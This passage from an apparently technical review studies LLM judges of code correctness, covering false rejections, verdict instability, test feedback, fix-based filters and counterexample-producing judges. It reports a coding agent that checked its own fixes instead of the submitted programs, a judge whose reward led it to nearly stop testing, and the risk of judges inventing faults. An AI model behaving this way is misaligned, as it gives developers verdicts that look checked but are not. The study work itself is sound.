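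### Labels and repeated runs

The tester should run every program against the strongest available tests and confirm that those tests fail on a program with a known bug. That check would have exposed the MBPP tests that never ran. The tester should then investigate the programs labeled "correct" that the judge rejected, along with a random sample of those it accepted. Farrag concentrated on rejected programs, and doing so can make judges look better than they are. The buggy programs should include real mistakes, which Mahmud's judges missed more often than artificial ones.

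Tests can't label qualities such as readability, so people have to label them, and they disagree. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), six people rated developers' descriptions of their code changes from 0 to 4. The ratings were at least two points apart on 45% to 50% of the descriptions, depending on the criterion. He, Shan and colleagues recommend comparing the judge with a human rater whose ratings are left out of the reference, and reporting separate results for items on which people agree and items on which they disagree.

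Each condition also needs repeated runs. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' answers to 50 general prompts ten times at temperature zero. It gave the same verdict every time on 40 prompts, but on the other ten, about a third of its repeated verdicts contradicted each other. The same model still won overall in every run. One run may therefore be enough to estimate an average over many programs, but it can't show whether the prompt or chance changed the verdict on a particular program.

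A pilot can catch mistakes in the test itself. Farrag's pilot, on 5% of the tasks, exposed a wrong function name that had made every HumanEval program appear impossible to load.

### Reading a table of changed verdicts

The judge grades the same programs under each prompt, so the tester can count the verdicts that changed. This table covers Farrag's 2,537 pairs of verdicts on programs labelled correct. The two figures marked "about" are estimates from the published rates.

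| | Full: YES | Full: NO |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: YES | about 2,110 | 158 |
| Direct: NO | 22 | about 247 |

Only the 180 changed verdicts affect the difference between the prompts:

rise in false rejections = (158 − 22) / 2,537 = 5.4 points

If all the pairs were independent, the standard error would be

√(158 + 22 − (158 − 22)² / 2,537) / 2,537 = 0.52 points

and the 95% interval would run from 4.3 to 6.4 points. The pairs aren't independent, though. Six judges saw each program, and many problems appeared in both Python and Java, so one unclear requirement could change several verdicts at once. Farrag grouped the verdicts into 281 clusters of related tasks and obtained an interval of 4.0 to 6.7 points, about a third wider.

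The same formula gives a rough sample size for a new test. If a single judge changed its verdicts as often as Farrag's did, 150 correct programs from separate tasks would give an interval of about 4 points either side of the estimate. About 650 programs would narrow it to 2 points either side.

The tester should decide in advance how large a difference would matter. Farrag uses a margin of five points. If the interval for the difference lies wholly above five, the difference is large enough to justify switching prompts. If it lies wholly between −5 and +5, any difference is too small to justify switching. If it contains five, as Farrag's does, the result is inconclusive. Farrag calls the margin generous because it is about half of the newer judges' false-rejection rate under Direct. A team that receives many programs might choose a smaller margin.

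A second table should cover the buggy programs, with its own margin, because a missed bug may cost far more than a false alarm.

### Automated gates and human readers

When an automated gate accepts or rejects programs and nobody reads the explanations, Farrag's results favour a verdict-only prompt, at least if the judge can think before answering. For a model that can't, Mahmud's results suggest asking for the analysis before the verdict and checking that false acceptances don't rise too much.

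Reasoning before grading also uses more tokens. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had the small thinking model gpt-oss-20b judge programs with a single word, then let it reason first on a sample of 498. Its balanced accuracy rose from 62.4% to 67.8%, and the reasoning took a median of 1,101 tokens per program. The probability it gave to "Yes" also separated correct from buggy programs better, so the gain didn't come only from the judge becoming stricter or more lenient.

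If a developer will read the review, an explanation may be worth a few extra false rejections. One compromise is to ask for an explanation but not a fix, which caused fewer false rejections in Farrag's audited data than asking for both. Jin and Chen suggest that the explanation should cite the exact clause the code violates, give a concrete input on which it fails, and separate possible risks from confirmed violations. They did not test this advice, but it addresses the vague claims of faulty logic behind many false rejections.

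A team could also make two calls, asking first for only a verdict and then for an explanation of each rejection, so that the request for an explanation couldn't affect the verdict. At Farrag's adjudicated rates, 100 submissions, 10 of them buggy, would need about 13 explanation calls. Farrag notes that this arrangement is untested. The judge would also have to explain its mistaken rejections, and it might invent faults to do so.

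### Showing the judge what the program returns

Many requirements include examples, such as an input and the value the function should return. Farrag ran these examples and added the results to the explain-and-fix prompt, listing the returned value, the expected value and whether they matched.

| Error rate | Change when the judge saw the results | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| False rejections, audited labels | −1.5 points | −2.7 to −0.4 |
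| False rejections, adjudicated labels | −0.4 points | −1.4 to 0.5 |
| False acceptances, audited labels | −0.5 points | −0.8 to −0.1 |

The effect is small, and false rejections show no clear change on adjudicated labels. Among correct programs, 96 rejections became acceptances and 57 acceptances became rejections. Even with the results, judges rejected 14.4% of correct programs, compared with 10.6% under the verdict-only prompt. Judges often object to how a program handles unusual inputs that the examples don't cover, which may be why the results changed so few verdicts. Some requirements, including 14 of the 40 in QuixBugs, have no examples to run.

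Full test results can have a much larger effect. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, asked six models to review patches that coding agents had written for real Python projects. One patch was meant to make Django reject lookup values other than True and False. It contained this check:

```
self.rhs not in (True, False)
```

The check looks right, but Python treats 1 as equal to True, so the patch still accepts the number 1.

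GPT-4.1 rejected 69% of defective submissions and 62% of acceptable ones when it was given an organised but unverified summary of the change and its possible omissions. With the official test results instead, GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B each judged all 122 submissions correctly, and both error rates fell for five of the six models.

These figures are an upper limit because the official tests also determined the labels, so the models only had to read the answer. But the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, still sometimes reported that tests had failed when the evidence showed they had passed. Guo and colleagues recommend that software act directly on a clear test result instead of asking a small model to interpret it.

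### Using the judge's fix as evidence

Jin and Chen designed a filter that runs the judge's proposed fix to check whether the rejection was justified. It applies only when the judge answers NO and supplies a fix.

1. GPT-4o generates extra test inputs from the requirement and its examples.
2. The filter runs the submitted program and the fix on the benchmark's tests and the extra inputs.
3. If both programs pass and return the same outputs, the fix was unnecessary, and the filter changes the verdict to YES.
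4. If the submitted program passes and the fix fails, the filter also changes the verdict to YES.
5. If the submitted program fails and the fix passes, the NO stands.
6. If both fail, the filter falls back on the benchmark's tests and lets the judge reconsider up to twice, with the failed tests in view. If that doesn't resolve the case, the NO stands.

The faulty gcd function never returns an answer and the fix passes, so the filter would keep the rejection. If a judge rejected the repaired function and proposed a loop that gave the same results, the filter would accept the function.

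Averaged over Jin and Chen's five judges, false rejections fell sharply:

| Benchmark | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% | 16.3% |
| MBPP | 69.0% | 28.9% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% | 24.0% |

False acceptances rose slightly in most cases, for example from 0% to 1.8% for GPT-4o on HumanEval. The filter also relied on the benchmark's own tests, and a team that already has good tests needs a judge less.

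Farrag reran the filter with newer judges and with the MBPP tests working. The filter reversed 62 of the judges' 195 false rejections of Python programs. In 39 of these cases the fix behaved the same as the submitted program, and in the other 23 it failed where the submitted program did not. False rejections fell from 12.5% to 8.6%, and false acceptances rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. The filter did equally well using only the examples in the requirement, which a real reviewer would have.

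The filter reversed a smaller share of rejections in the replication partly because many of those rejections were right. In 82 cases, the fix and the "correct" program returned different outputs on some generated input. The requirement allowed that input in 64 cases. Of those 64, it supported the fix's output in 57 and the original program's in 2. The filter reversed 30 of the 58 rejections of programs that Farrag's adjudication hadn't shown to be defective.

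### Agents that can run the code

A judge allowed to run code might not run the program it is judging. Farrag gave 300 HumanEval programs to Codex, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, with GPT-6.2 Astra as its model. The agent accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones (18.2%). Under the same prompt, the six judges without tools rejected an average of 8.8% of the correct programs.

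The agent ran commands in 171 reviews. In 168 of them, it ran only its own fixed version of the submitted program. It ran the program as submitted just once. All 171 reviews ended in NO, so the agent seems to have rejected programs after reading them and used its tools mainly to check its fixes. Tools may not explain its high false-rejection rate, because GPT-6 Luna, from the same company, rejected 16.8% of correct programs without tools.

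One remedy is to make the judge produce an input on which the submitted program fails. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a judge called ARBITER to do this for competitive programming. It can write and run its own tests before returning a verdict and a diagnosis. For most rejections, it also supplies a short program that generates the failing input. Separate software then checks that the input is legal and that the submission fails on it. An input that passes both checks proves that the program is wrong, but the program may still be wrong if the judge finds no such input.

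Training raised the judge's accuracy from 71.4% to 87.4% on a set of 900 programs from a 2026 contest series. The trained judge also found valid counterexamples for 62.7% of the buggy programs across this set and another benchmark, up from 40.6%. Three competitive programmers checked 400 of its diagnoses. Its counterexamples worked for 71.6% of the correct diagnoses but only 10.3% of the wrong or empty ones, so a working counterexample is a good sign that the diagnosis is right. But the software that checked the counterexamples had a reference solution. Without one, someone has to work out from the requirement what the program should have returned.

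### Ranking candidates and training with verdicts

Some systems generate many programs and use a judge to pick the best. Yes-or-no verdicts leave many programs tied. A system can break the ties with mean scores, which carry more information when the judge hasn't reasoned first, or by running the judge several times and counting its verdicts. Deng and colleagues counted verdicts, then chose at random among the programs that ARBITER accepted most often. The table shows how often the chosen program was correct when a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 64 candidates per problem.

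| Selection method | LiveCodeBench | OJBench |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 66.2% | 28.9% |
| One ARBITER review per program | 82.6% | 43.6% |
| Eight reviews per program | 84.6% | 46.3% |
| Perfect choice | 86.3% | 50.0% |

The first review provided most of the gain. In one training comparison, ARBITER's median response was about 13,000 to 17,000 tokens long. At those lengths, reviewing each of the 64 candidates once would take around a million tokens per problem, and reviewing each eight times would take seven to nine million.

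When a judge's verdicts are used as the reward for training a code-writing model, wrong verdicts penalise correct programs or reward buggy ones. Deng and colleagues did not study that use, but they found that the reward used to train the judge itself affects how it works. When they rewarded it only for correct verdicts, on data where 85% of the programs were faulty, it almost stopped testing, with average tool calls per program falling from 4.9 to less than one. Its validation accuracy stayed between 56% and 58%. They then changed the reward for faulty programs, giving 0.05 for rejecting the program, 0.75 for finding an input that broke it, and the remaining 0.20 for smaller steps.

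They also tried an extra penalty for accepting buggy programs. On the harder contest problems, their published figures imply these counts:

| | No extra penalty | Extra penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs rejected | 49 of 210 | 78 of 210 |
| Buggy programs accepted | 46 of 420 | 31 of 420 |

The penalty made the judge stricter but no better at telling correct code from incorrect code (d' was about 2.0 before and 1.8 after). Deng and colleagues left the penalty out of the final version.

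### Sending doubtful verdicts to tests

A team could save money by accepting the judge's confident verdicts and running tests only on the doubtful ones. This requires a reliable signal of doubt, but Campos and colleagues found that the available signals are weak or don't transfer to new kinds of code. They tested two models that judged their own programs in one word. One signal was the model's confidence, the probability it gave to its verdict. Another came from a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether the verdict was right.

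The table shows how often each signal ranked a right verdict above a wrong one, where 50% is chance. The researchers trained the probe on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and also tested it on BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks.

| Judge and signal | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, confidence | 67% | 55% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, probe | 70% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b, confidence | 57% | 60% |
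| gpt-oss-20b, probe | 83% | 48% |

The best predictor of a right verdict, gpt-oss-20b's probe, did no better than chance on the other benchmark, and none of the other predictors transferred reliably in both directions. Much of what the predictors detected was whether the judge struggled with a problem, rather than whether it had misjudged a particular program. They are therefore more useful for deciding which tasks need tests than for choosing among programs for the same task.

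A judge's confidence is even less useful when the judge reasons first. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that the verdict only repeated a decision already in the written reasoning.

Running the judge several times gives an alternative signal. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which used general questions, the majority verdict from three runs matched the majority verdict from 50 runs 90% of the time, and reaching 95% took 11 runs. For the least stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 runs. Peng and colleagues also found that majority voting helped, with diminishing returns. But voting can't correct an error that the judge keeps making. Farrag's judges repeated most of their false rejections on a second run, so a rule that tested code only when the two runs disagreed would have missed most of them.

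Model-written tests can also mislead. Guo and colleagues built a review system that first rejected empty patches and patches that introduced errors detectable without running the code. For each remaining patch, a model wrote a test, which the system kept only if the unpatched project failed it. The system then accepted the patch if the patched project passed the test and rejected it otherwise. Patches without a usable test went to Llama-3.1-8B, which voted five times and could answer "uncertain".

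On 121 submissions, the system rejected 76% of the defective ones but also 21 of the 32 acceptable ones. Llama made 19 of the 21 false rejections. Of the patches that failed their generated test, 82% were defective, compared with 74% of all submissions. Only 30% of the patches that passed were acceptable, barely more than the 26% among all submissions. Guo and colleagues therefore advise against accepting a patch just because it passed one generated test.
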